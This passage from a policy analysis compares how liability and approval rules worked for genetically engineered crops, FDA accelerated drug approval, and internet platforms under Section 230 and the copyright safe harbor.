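The economic damage is better documented. Some foreign buyers avoided American corn, and growers who had never planted StarLink received less for their crop. The economists Colin Carter and Aaron Smith later estimated that the scare lowered corn prices by about 7 percent for a year. The 2000 US corn crop was worth roughly $18 billion, so the estimate implies a loss of more than $1 billion, though farm subsidies would have offset part of it. In 2003, Aventis and a seed company settled with growers for $110 million.

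In 2006, traces of an unapproved herbicide-tolerant rice appeared in the American long-grain supply. Bayer had acquired the variety after its developers stopped field trials in 2001, and no one had ever sold it. The FDA saw no food-safety problem, and the USDA granted the rice nonregulated status within months. But Japan stopped importing American long-grain rice, the European Union demanded tests, and prices fell. The USDA investigated for more than a year but could not determine how the rice had escaped, and it took no enforcement action. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to about 11,000 farmers.

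The harm from herbicide-tolerant crops built up more slowly. Most of them survive glyphosate, and many farmers sprayed little else year after year. In many places, weeds evolved resistance. Monsanto responded with soybeans and cotton that could also survive dicamba, an older herbicide that can evaporate after spraying and damage neighboring fields.

Dividing the work among agencies made this worse. The USDA cleared the seeds in January 2015, but the EPA did not approve a less volatile form of dicamba for use on the growing crops until November 2016. Monsanto sold seed in the meantime, and some farmers illegally sprayed older versions of dicamba. In 2017, the first season of legal use, weed scientists estimated that dicamba had injured about 3.6 million acres of soybeans. Federal courts threw out the EPA's approvals in 2020 and 2024, and in 2025 the agency proposed allowing the sprays again.

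| Event | Main harm | Who bore it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarLink maize, 2000 | Lost sales and lower prices; no confirmed illness | Corn growers and food companies | Aventis and a seed company, $110 million to growers |
| Unapproved rice, 2006 | Lost exports; no known illness | Rice growers | Bayer, up to $750 million |
| Glyphosate-resistant weeds | Costlier weed control | Farmers, including some whose neighbors had overused glyphosate | Mostly the farmers themselves |
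| Dicamba drift, from 2015 | Damaged crops | Neighboring growers | Bayer, up to $400 million under a 2020 settlement |

Lawsuits provided much of the remedy here, as they had for asbestos, because farmers could show what they had lost and identify the company responsible. No such remedy existed for resistant weeds, which resulted from the decisions of thousands of growers. The National Academies also found that the United States had not settled who was responsible when engineered traits turned up by accident on other farms.

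### Low risk or good controls?

The lack of confirmed illness could mean that the crops were never very dangerous or that the remaining controls kept the dangerous ones off the market. StarLink and the rice help distinguish these explanations, because in both cases the controls failed and people ate a product that regulators had not cleared for food. No one is known to have become ill, which suggests that the risk was low. This evidence is weak, however, because StarLink grew on less than 1 percent of American corn acreage and the protein in the rice was already present in approved crops.

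Some controls did stop a hazard. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer put a gene from Brazil nuts into soybeans to improve animal feed. Tests on blood from people with nut allergies showed that the new protein was an allergen, and Pioneer dropped the project before any of the soybeans went on sale. A firm that cared less about its reputation might not have run the test.

The evidence that controls mattered is much stronger on farms. Bt crops, which contain an insecticidal protein from a soil bacterium, would be expected to breed resistant insects, just as glyphosate bred resistant weeds. The US government required Bt plants to contain a high dose of the protein and farmers to plant a nearby refuge of non-Bt crops. Insects from the refuge survive and mate with the few resistant ones, which slows the spread of resistance. The National Academies committee found that target insects were slow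 to evolve resistance under this strategy. Resistance appeared where the dose was too low or farmers did not maintain refuges, and in India pink bollworms resistant to two Bt toxins became widespread.

Glyphosate-tolerant crops had no comparable requirement. Comparing them with Bt crops does not isolate the effect of refuges, because a Bt plant produces its toxin all the time, while a tolerant crop puts pressure on weeds only when the farmer sprays. Even so, the case of the Indian bollworms suggests that refuges helped keep resistance to Bt low.

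The EPA could impose refuges because a plant that makes a pesticide falls under pesticide law. A herbicide-tolerant plant does not, and the USDA loses its authority over such a plant once it has cleared it. This gap came from relying on older statutes. But the EPA also licenses glyphosate and could have attached conditions to its use, so the law does not fully explain the inaction. The 2016 committee recommended giving environmental regulators the power to impose continuing requirements and monitoring after approval.

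Low risk therefore explains much of the health record, and the refuges explain part of the difference between insects and weeds. Neither finding is easy to apply to other crops, because only two engineered traits, insect resistance and herbicide tolerance, have spread widely. The committee warned against assuming that future traits would behave like them.

### Europe as the comparison

The European Union took a precautionary approach. Its main law on genetically modified organisms, from 2001, requires case-by-case authorization before anyone can grow or sell one. European farmers grow only one engineered crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain.

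Europeans gained no visible health advantage from this caution on the measures the National Academies examined. They also seem to have given up less than the technology's promoters expected. The committee found that Bt crops protected yields where pests were severe and reduced insecticide spraying, but it found no significant change in the growth rate of US national yields after farmers adopted engineered varieties.

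Europe is the closest available comparison for what would have happened under different rules, but it is not independent of the American case. It imports large amounts of engineered soy for livestock feed, and its regulators could watch 30 years of American use before deciding whether to loosen their rules. Foreign rules also affected American rice growers, who lost money in 2006 because foreign governments had not approved a product that American regulators considered safe. Their losses would have been much smaller if every country had followed American rules.

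The EU has moved towards the American position for some plants. Newer gene-editing tools such as CRISPR can make small, targeted changes without adding foreign DNA, but in 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made this way fell under the 2001 law. In June 2026 the EU adopted a separate regulation for them, which will apply from July 17, 2028, according to the European Commission. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced will be exempt from the older rules once authorities verify that they qualify. Plants with more extensive changes will still need a risk assessment and authorization.

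The EU reform excludes plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides from its lighter regulatory category, however small the genetic change, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. This exception reflects American experience. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, count it among the reform's limitations, along with the lack of a similar route for edited animals and microbes.

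### American rules since 2020

In 2020 the USDA tried to bring its rules closer to the product-based ideal. Its SECURE rule exempted many plants that conventional breeding could have produced and let developers decide for themselves whether a plant qualified. The department reported that its reviews took about 41 days on average. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered and gene-edited plants would receive no oversight.

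In December 2024, a federal court in California threw out the rule because the USDA had violated the law on how agencies make regulations. The ruling restored the older system, with its plant-pest trigger. That system was still in use in November 2026, when the USDA invited comments on a petition to deregulate an engineered corn (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

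The USDA wants to loosen the rules again. APHIS (2025), the USDA branch that reviews the crops, stated that it has no legal duty to carry out the environmental reviews it has traditionally done before deregulating one. The following May, the USDA asked in its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) whether it should stop distinguishing between engineered and conventional organisms in its plant-pest rules. It reported that decades of reviews had revealed no materially different risks. That is relevant evidence about plant pests, but those reviews were never designed to detect resistant weeds or dicamba drift, the problems that cost farmers most in later years.

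## Drugs: accelerated approval in the United States since 1992

Drug companies work under a much stricter default than chemical or seed companies. The FDA must approve each new drug before anyone can sell it, and since 1962 the company has had to supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe. A company usually tests the drug on a few dozen people to find a tolerable dose, then on a few hundred to look for an effect, and finally on hundreds or thousands of people randomly assigned to the drug or a comparison treatment. The last stage usually measures a clinical endpoint, an outcome that matters to patients in itself, such as how long they live or whether they have a stroke.

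Accelerated approval lets a company start selling before it has finished that last stage.

### The bargain of 1992

The AIDS epidemic made the usual wait for drug approval hard to defend. In the trial that led the FDA to approve AZT, the first HIV drug, in 1987, 19 of 137 patients on the placebo died within six months, compared with 1 of 145 on the drug. Activists argued that people with a fatal disease should be free to risk taking unproven treatments, and in October 1988 more than a thousand of them protested outside the agency's headquarters. Ten days later the government published FDA's *Investigational New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations* (1988), which it had already been preparing, to speed treatments to "desperately ill patients".

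The FDA approved the next two HIV drugs, didanosine and zalcitabine, because they raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA's 26 New Molecular Entity Approvals in 1992*, the agency approved zalcitabine in eight months. A CD4 count is a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about and that researchers can read much sooner. Regulators had long accepted a few surrogates, such as blood pressure, because good evidence linked them to strokes and deaths, but the evidence for CD4 counts was weaker.

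The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992) turned this practice into a general rule. Its stated purpose was to speed the marketing of drugs that treated serious or life-threatening illnesses and offered a meaningful benefit over existing treatment. The surrogate endpoint only had to be "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. In return, the company had to run trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA gained a faster procedure for withdrawing the drug if the trials failed or the company did not pursue them diligently.

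The FDA knew that surrogate measures could be misleading. It cited a trial, in people who had survived heart attacks, of drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Among patients who took either of two of these drugs, 63 of 755 died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

Paul Leber, who ran the FDA division that would review Alzheimer's drugs, objected to the rule. He argued that early access to promising drugs was not the same as early access to safe and effective ones, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is Inconsistent with FD&C Act*. In response to a similar comment, the agency predicted that the program would not put large numbers of ineffective drugs on the market. It also expected that confirmatory trials would usually be under way by the time of approval, but did not require this.

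Congress wrote the 1992 rule into statute in 1997, as FDA's *Guidance for Industry* explains, and broadened it in 2012. The 2012 law, the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, added innovation to the rule's original aim of access for patients. Congress called for faster development and review of "innovative new medicines" and acknowledged that this might mean "fewer, smaller, or shorter clinical trials", but said that the FDA's high standards should not change.

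### What patients gained

The strongest evidence for accelerated approval comes from HIV. In March 1996 the FDA approved indinavir, one of the first protease inhibitors, because it reduced the amount of virus in the blood and raised CD4 counts. Eleven months later, researchers stopped a trial early because adding indinavir to two older drugs had cut the share of patients who developed AIDS or died from 11 percent to 6 percent. American deaths from AIDS fell from about 50,000 in 1995 to fewer than 20,000 in 1998.

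If that whole decline had come a year later, roughly 30,000 more people would have died. This figure overstates the benefit of accelerated approval. Ritonavir, a similar drug that reached the market in the same month, already had trial results showing fewer deaths, so the ordinary rules would not have delayed it for long. Some patients were also getting the new drugs through trials and early-access schemes. Even a tenth of the figure, though, is 3,000 lives. CD4 counts and viral load turned out to be good surrogates for combination therapy, and the FDA later accepted viral load for ordinary approvals.

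Imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukemia, was a similar success. The FDA approved it in May 2001, after a review of about ten weeks, because patients' blood counts returned to normal and the cells carrying the cancer's characteristic genetic defect became rarer. In a later trial of newly diagnosed patients, 89 percent of those who started on imatinib were alive after five years, compared with about a third of Americans diagnosed in the early 1990s. The trial's patients were younger and fitter than average, which explains part of the gap but far from all of it.

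Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, tried to add up the program's gains. For 90 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020, they estimated how many people on Medicare, the federal insurance program for Americans aged 65 and over, received the drugs before the FDA converted the approval to a regular one or the use was withdrawn. They applied the survival results from each drug's trials to those patients.

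Early access through accelerated approval gave about 179,000 patients a total of 76,000 extra years of life, or roughly five months per patient. Three approvals produced 68 percent of the gain: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for lung cancer. The other 87 approvals together added about 24,000 years. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit, and 17 percent received one for a use that was later withdrawn. Early access cost Medicare an additional $20.1 billion, about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

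These figures are model estimates. When a prescription could have been for more than one use, the researchers assigned it to the one with a survival benefit, which tends to inflate the gains. But they left out patients outside Medicare and did not count relief from symptoms. The finding that a few excellent drugs account for most of the gains from early access is probably more reliable than the total, so a reform that delayed those drugs to block weak ones could easily do more harm than good.

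### What the confirmatory trials found

Few accelerated approvals now go to HIV drugs. According to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, drugs for infectious diseases made up 65 percent of accelerated approvals in the program's first decade, and cancer drugs made up 83 percent in its third. The FDA had converted 44 of the first decade's 52 accelerated approvals to regular approval. The cancer approvals relied mostly on tumor shrinkage, which predicts survival less reliably than viral load does in HIV.

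Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, identified 129 cancer indications approved this way from 2013 to 2023. An indication is one approved use of a drug, so a drug can have several. They focused on the 46 indications approved from 2013 to 2017, all of which had more than five years to produce results. They counted a clinical benefit only if a confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

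| Outcome for the 46 indications, after a median of 6.3 years | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Confirmatory trial still pending | 7 | 15% |
| Shown to have a clinical benefit | 20 | 43% |

The last row overlaps with the others. The FDA converted 29 indications, but only 20 had a demonstrated benefit, so it must have converted at least nine without one. Excluding the seven pending trials raises the share with a demonstrated benefit to about half.

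Liu and colleagues also examined all 48 conversions over the full decade. The FDA based 19 on survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time before a cancer grows or the patient dies), and seven on the share of patients whose tumors shrank. It granted the remaining one despite a negative trial. Cliff, quoted in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), was concerned that the FDA "relinquishes significant leverage" when it converts an approval, because finishing further trials or withdrawing the drug then becomes harder.

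*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covered every cancer indication granted accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of the 166 indications to full approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still pending. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival for 34 of the 102 converted indications. Only 35 of the trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

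These results are a fair test of the FDA's 1992 prediction. Of the 132 cancer indications with a final decision, 23 percent failed. Whether that is a lot depends on how many failures one would accept to get drugs like imatinib. A more awkward finding is that nobody has shown that patients live longer for about two-thirds of the successes.

### Is survival the right test?

Many oncologists and patient groups think survival is too strict or too slow a test. Patients with some slow-growing lymphomas typically live for well over a decade, so a trial that waited for enough deaths might not finish until the drug was no longer of interest. Patients in the comparison group also often switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, which hides its effect on survival.

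Imatinib shows how serious the second problem can be. In the trial of newly diagnosed patients, about two-thirds of the comparison group switched to imatinib. After ten years, 83 percent of those who had started on imatinib were alive, compared with 79 percent of those who had started on the treatment it replaced, a small difference for one of the most effective cancer drugs.

That is a good argument against treating survival as the only test, but Liu and colleagues also accepted quality of life, and imatinib did well on that. Their critics have to defend drugs that have not been shown to improve either. A delay in tumor growth may well be worthwhile if it also postpones pain, but patients can't know whether it does unless researchers ask trial participants, and only about a third of the trials in the Tibau study reported doing so.

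Julia Beaver and Richard Pazdur, two FDA oncologists, defended the program in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. They argued that faster approval can be expected to let through a few drugs whose benefit is never confirmed, and that this does not mean the program has failed. They are right, because a regulator can err by delaying effective drugs as well as by approving ineffective ones. Their argument also implies that the harm from unconfirmed drugs should be kept as low as possible, which depends on how quickly the failures are withdrawn.

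Ending accelerated approval would not guarantee better evidence. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a JAMA study which found that, over the past two decades, most FDA approvals of adult cancer drugs were regular approvals for additional uses based on surrogate endpoints. Accelerated approval at least requires the company to run another trial.

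### Useless drugs and dangerous ones

A drug that doesn't work can still hurt patients, because it has side effects and may replace a better treatment. But ineffectiveness is a different failure from direct harm, and the FDA tends to discover the two in different ways.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence on direct harm. It followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. It counted a safety event whenever a company withdrew a drug for safety reasons, or the FDA added a boxed warning (its most serious kind) or issued a safety communication. It found 123 events affecting 71 of the drugs (32 percent). After adjustment for other characteristics, events were about 2.2 times as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval as among other drugs (95 percent confidence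 interval 1.15 to 4.21).

This suggests, but does not prove, that accelerated approval lets through more unknown risks, which makes sense because the early trials are smaller and shorter. Drugs for deadly diseases are often harsher, and required follow-up trials may reveal dangers that would go unnoticed in other drugs. The count also treats a minor safety communication as equal to a withdrawal. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports on a 25-year review by FDA staff that partly answers the concern about unknown risks. For cancer drugs, the agency had typically seen safety data on twice as many patients as it had used to judge effectiveness.

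Some confirmatory trials have found that a drug with promising results on a surrogate measure made patients worse off. Pepaxto received accelerated approval for multiple myeloma in February 2021. That July the FDA warned that patients taking it in the confirmatory trial appeared to be dying sooner than those on the comparison drug. Oxbryta raised hemoglobin levels in people with sickle cell disease, but Pfizer withdrew it in 2024 after trial data suggested that it might cause more pain crises and deaths. Without the required trials, doctors might well have kept prescribing both drugs.

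### Makena: twelve years on the market

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth prematurely. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on a trial of 463 women, in which 36 percent of those who took the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent on placebo. Fewer early births should mean fewer sick babies, but the trial was too small to show that. The placebo rate was also suspiciously high. The researchers had expected about 37 percent of untreated women to deliver early, close to the rate they saw with the drug.

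The confirmatory trial was slow partly because the drug was already in use. Doctors were recommending the hormone before the FDA approved Makena, and few American women wanted to risk getting a placebo, so the company recruited mostly in other countries. The trial enrolled 1,708 women over about nine years. The results, released in March 2019, showed that 11.0 percent of women on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent on placebo, and that the babies of women on the drug were no healthier.

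An advisory committee voted 9 to 7 that October to withdraw the drug, and FDA staff proposed doing so a year later. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which the FDA did not hold until October 2022. A panel then voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the FDA ended the approval in April 2023.

Makena's defenders made a serious argument that the drug might have helped the women in the first trial but not those in the second. Most women in the first trial were Black Americans at high risk of early birth, while only about 7 percent of those in the second were Black. FDA staff looked for a group that benefited in both trials and did not find one. Another trial in high-risk American women would have tested the argument better, but the drug's availability made such a trial almost impossible to run.

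Makena probably did little direct harm, though it can cause blood clots and depression. For four years after the negative result, pregnant women kept receiving painful injections that, according to the best evidence, did not work, and insurers paid for them.

### Elevidys: a danger found after approval

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the muscles, mainly in boys. A modified virus carries a gene for a shortened form of dystrophin, the protein that patients lack. The FDA first granted Elevidys accelerated approval in June 2023, for children aged four and five who could still walk. The surrogate was the amount of shortened dystrophin in their muscles. Four months later, a randomized trial missed its main goal of better movement after a year.

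In June 2024 the FDA widened the approval anyway. American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Expands Approval of Gene Therapy for Patients with Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* reported that patients aged four and over received traditional approval if they could walk and accelerated approval if they could not. Peter Marks, who headed the center responsible for gene therapies, overruled staff reviewers. According to Healio (2024), the agency reasoned that the drug worked in a similar way in both groups, so higher protein levels would probably help patients who could no longer walk. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2024), a patient group, welcomed the decision. Families had a strong reason to want the drug early, because muscle that a boy loses while waiting for a trial does not grow back.

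In 2025, two boys who could not walk died of acute liver failure after gene therapy. AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025) separates these from a third death, of an adult in a trial of a related therapy that used the same type of virus to treat a different muscle disease. Doctors set the dose by body weight, so older patients receive much more virus than small children, which may explain why the deaths occurred among older patients.

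In June the manufacturer, Sarepta, stopped shipments for patients who could not walk. On July 18 the FDA asked it to stop all shipments. The company refused, then agreed three days later. BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys* quotes the chief executive as explaining that Sarepta needed a productive relationship with the agency. Shipments for patients who could walk resumed later that month. In November the FDA added a boxed warning, removed the approval for patients who could not walk and ordered a safety study of about 200 patients.

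The standard process might not have prevented these deaths, since trial patients would have received the same virus, but it would probably have exposed fewer patients and monitored them more closely. The FDA had approved the treatment by extrapolating from younger, lighter children to a group in which nobody had completed a controlled trial. A similar effect on protein levels could not show whether a much larger dose would be safe for the liver.

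The harm from Elevidys was at least easy to detect. The boys were hospitalized within two months of a single infusion, and the FDA (2025) had listed liver deaths as a possible signal in its report for the first quarter of the year. A drug's failure to help is harder to detect because it produces no comparable sign in any one patient.

| Drug | Problem | First public warning | Sales stopped | Lag |
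|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makena | No benefit | March 2019 | April 2023 | 49 months |
| Pepaxto | Possible earlier deaths | July 2021 | October 2021 | 3 months |
| Oxbryta | Possible pain crises and deaths | July 2024 | September 2024 | 2 months |
| Elevidys, for patients unable to walk | Liver deaths | March 2025 | June 2025 | 3 months |

Four well-known drugs are too few to establish a rule, but a study of four withdrawn cancer indications also found long delays. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) reports that 12 to 113 months passed between approval and the first negative trial results, and another 1 to 47 months before withdrawal.

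### The incentive to finish late

Suppose a drug with accelerated approval earns $400 million a year, and its maker thinks the confirmatory trial has a 60 percent chance of success. Success would raise sales by only 10 percent, because most insurers already cover the drug, and failure would end sales. Finishing the trial therefore changes expected annual revenue by 0.6 × $40 million − 0.4 × $400 million, a loss of $136 million. Finishing would raise expected revenue only if the company were more than about 91 percent sure of success. Without accelerated approval, the company would earn nothing until the trial succeeded, so finishing would add 0.6 × $440 million, or $264 million, to expected annual revenue.

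Real companies have other reasons to finish their confirmatory trials, including their reputation with doctors and the FDA's power to withdraw the drug, and most do finish. But the data fit the example. In the Tibau study, drugs whose confirmatory trials showed a survival benefit reached regular approval in a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for the rest. Part of this difference arises because researchers can stop a trial early when a drug works very well. Companies with better drugs also have less to fear from the result.

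Whether the confirmatory trial is already running at approval matters even more. When it was, conversion to full approval took a median of 2.78 years, and when it was not, 5.59 years. About a fifth of the trials had not started at approval, contrary to what the FDA had expected in 1992. A trial that has already enrolled its patients is much harder to delay and avoids the enrollment problem that slowed Makena's trial.

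*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals the FDA's drug center had granted since 1992 had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had trials past their original completion date, and four were between five and twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid (the public insurance program for people with low incomes) spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on 18 drugs with overdue trials.

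The count understates the problem because it leaves out trials that finished late. A study that HCPLive covered found that most confirmatory trials missed their agreed dates and that manufacturers faced few consequences. Even completed trials may not establish clinical benefit. For 61 percent of the 38 drugs in *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, every confirmatory trial also relied on surrogate endpoints. Liu told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that companies have little incentive to study clinical outcomes after conversion, because the trial might be negative.

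### The 2022 law and its results

Congress acted after the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, in June 2021. The drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, but two large trials had given conflicting results on whether it slowed the disease. None of the FDA's outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed the drug worked. The agency gave the manufacturer, Biogen, until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial. Medicare limited the drug's use by refusing to pay for it outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

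In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be underway before approval or within a set period afterwards. Companies must report their progress every six months, and failing to pursue a trial diligently became illegal. Congress also replaced the slow hearing process that had kept Makena on sale with a shorter procedure. The FDA first used the new procedure in February 2024, to withdraw Pepaxto's approval. This was an easy test, since the company had stopped selling the drug in the United States more than two years earlier.

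It is too soon to know whether trials now finish faster, because most of those affected by the law are still running. The backlog had begun to shrink before the law passed. The inspector general noted that half of all withdrawals since 1992 had occurred after January 2021, when the FDA was pressing companies over cancer drugs that had failed their trials. Still, *The Unfinished Business of Reforming the FDA’s Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026), Penn LDI's notice for an October panel of experts, lists the quality, cost and completion of trials among the remaining problems.

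The 2022 law does little about the FDA's own judgment. In 2025 the HHS inspector general reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and found cause for concern in three (*How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*). Pharmacy Times (2025) names them as Aduhelm, Makena and Exondys 51, an older Duchenne drug from Sarepta. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers or advisers. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when an internal council must advise on an application. The FDA disagreed, and the recommendation was closed without action in May 2026.

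The FDA has also been extending the idea behind accelerated approval. In November 2025 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, then head of the center for gene therapies, proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments tailored to patients with very rare genetic defects. Success in several patients in a row could support approval, and the company would collect more data afterwards. Large trials are impossible for diseases this rare, so patients may otherwise have no treatment. But the FDA would again have to rely on evidence gathered after sales begin, and mistakes would be harder to detect with even fewer patients.

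The FDA still uses the original pathway often. In early December 2026, it granted accelerated approval to tirabrutinib for a rare lymphoma of the brain and spinal cord that has returned or resisted treatment (Eleazar, 2026, *FDA Grants Accelerated Approval to Tirabrutinib for R/R PCNSL*).

Two more of Sarepta's Duchenne drugs, Amondys 45 and Vyondys 53, are a harder test of the reformed system. Their confirmatory trial missed its main goal in late 2025, which the company blamed partly on pandemic disruption. Sarepta still applied to convert both drugs to traditional approval, and the FDA agreed to review the applications (Sarepta 2026). The agency now has clear authority to withdraw the drugs quickly if it decides the trial failed to confirm a benefit.

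## Internet platforms: Section 230 and the copyright safe harbor

Anyone may open a website without asking permission, so the main legal protection against harmful ones is the threat of a lawsuit afterwards. In 1996 the US Congress passed Section 230, which removed most of that threat for companies that carry other people's content. Two years later it created the copyright safe harbor, a weaker shield against copyright claims that the same companies keep only if they remove infringing material when its owner complains. Because both laws cover the same industry, comparing them shows how much the conditions attached to a liability shield matter.

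### Two rulings that made moderation risky

Under American libel law, a publisher such as a newspaper is legally responsible for what it prints, while a distributor such as a newsstand is responsible only if it knew, or had reason to know, that it was selling something defamatory. In the early 1990s, judges had to decide whether an online service was more like a publisher or a distributor.

CompuServe, an early online service, carried a daily newsletter called *Rumorville* that an outside contractor wrote and posted. A competitor of *Rumorville* complained that the newsletter had defamed it. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York ruled for CompuServe, treating it like a newsstand because it had no chance to review the newsletter before it appeared.

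Prodigy, a rival service, marketed itself to families. It published rules for users, screened messages for offensive words and appointed board leaders who could delete posts. In 1994 an anonymous user of its financial board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, of fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. A New York state judge ruled in 1995 that Prodigy was a publisher because it had chosen to police its boards. Stratton Oakmont was defrauding investors, and its leaders later pleaded guilty.

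These two rulings gave online services a legal reason to stop moderating. Because Prodigy had tried to keep its boards decent, it faced liability for anything it missed, while CompuServe won its case because it had not reviewed what it carried.

### What Congress protected

Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote what became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 in response to the Prodigy ruling. Its policy clause, quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), commits the United States to preserving a competitive free market for online services "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". The clause also includes a commitment to remove disincentives to develop tools that let parents restrict what their children see. Congress therefore wanted both growth and child safety, as it had wanted both innovation and safety in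 the chemicals law of 1976.

The policy clause has influenced judges, but the operative text gives two protections. Under the main one, no service may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else supplied. The other protects a service that removes material it considers objectionable, as long as it acts in good faith. Section 230 also preempts inconsistent state laws, but it does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

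Section 230 could have been read narrowly, to mean only that services no longer counted as publishers. They would then still have been liable as distributors once they knew about a defamatory post. The case that led courts to reject this reading began six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, when someone posted a message on America Online (AOL) advertising T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. It listed Kenneth Zeran in Seattle as the person to call, though he had nothing to do with it. Zeran was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL deleted the message, but new ones appeared, and he sued AOL for responding too slowly.

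In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states held that a distributor is a kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL even after Zeran complained. The judges reasoned that if every complaint exposed a service to liability, it would delete whatever anyone complained about and might stop looking for bad material, since looking would give it knowledge. Other courts followed, and in 2020 Justice Clarence Thomas argued that courts had read far more protection into the law than Congress wrote.

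*Herrick v. Grindr* (2019) is the clearest example of the harm the *Zeran* rule allows. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend created fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr and sent more than a thousand men to his home and workplace, some of them expecting him to resist as part of a rape fantasy. Grindr received about 100 complaints. Herrick sued, arguing that the app's design was defective because it had no way to keep an abuser off, but a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of his suit. He could still pursue the former boyfriend, whom prosecutors charged, but the company had no legal reason to act.

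Some judges have since narrowed the shield. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit denied protection to a roommate-matching site for questions it had written itself. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same court let parents of crash victims sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Three young men had died in a car that reached 123 miles an hour shortly after one of them opened the filter. The court allowed the claim because it concerned Snap's own product and did not depend on anything users had posted. Courts disagree about recommendation algorithms. An appeals court in Philadelphia held in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and fell outside the shield, while the court that decided *Zeran* ruled the other way in 2025 in a case against Facebook.

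### The copyright safe harbor

Copyright owners had more influence in Congress than libel victims did, and the law treats their claims differently. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects a website that hosts infringing material only if it meets several conditions. In its report, the Senate committee justified this protection on explicitly pro-growth grounds, arguing that companies might hesitate to invest in the internet's speed and capacity without knowing their liability.

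The copyright owner starts the procedure by sending a notice that identifies the work and the copy. The platform must remove the copy promptly and tell the person who posted it. That person can send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner has sued. A platform must also close the accounts of repeat infringers, but it does not have to search for infringing material.

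| | Section 230 (1996) | Copyright safe harbor (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | Most claims over users' posts, such as libel | Copyright infringement |
| Effect of a valid complaint | None | The platform must remove the material or lose its protection |
| Remedy for a wrongful removal | None | Counter-notice; damages if the complainant knowingly misrepresented the facts |
| Likely error | Leaving up harmful material | Removing lawful material |

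Copyright law and Section 230 push hosts toward opposite errors. Suppose a video earns its host $1 and a complaint against it has a 2 percent chance of being valid. If the host would owe $5,000 for keeping an infringing video, keeping this one has an expected cost of $100. The host should remove it without checking, even if the chance of infringement is only one in a thousand. The $5,000 figure is modest, since American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work willfully infringed. Under Section 230, the expected legal cost of keeping a post is zero, however likely the post is to be defamatory, so only the host's conscience, users and advertisers give it a reason to act.

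In 2004 the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom tested how hosts respond to complaints under European law, which uses a similar notice rule for most kinds of illegal content. It put an 1871 text by the writer Multatuli, long out of copyright, on websites at ten internet providers and complained to each in the name of an invented copyright holder. Seven providers removed it. The sample is tiny, but a quick look at the text would have shown that it was too old to be under copyright.

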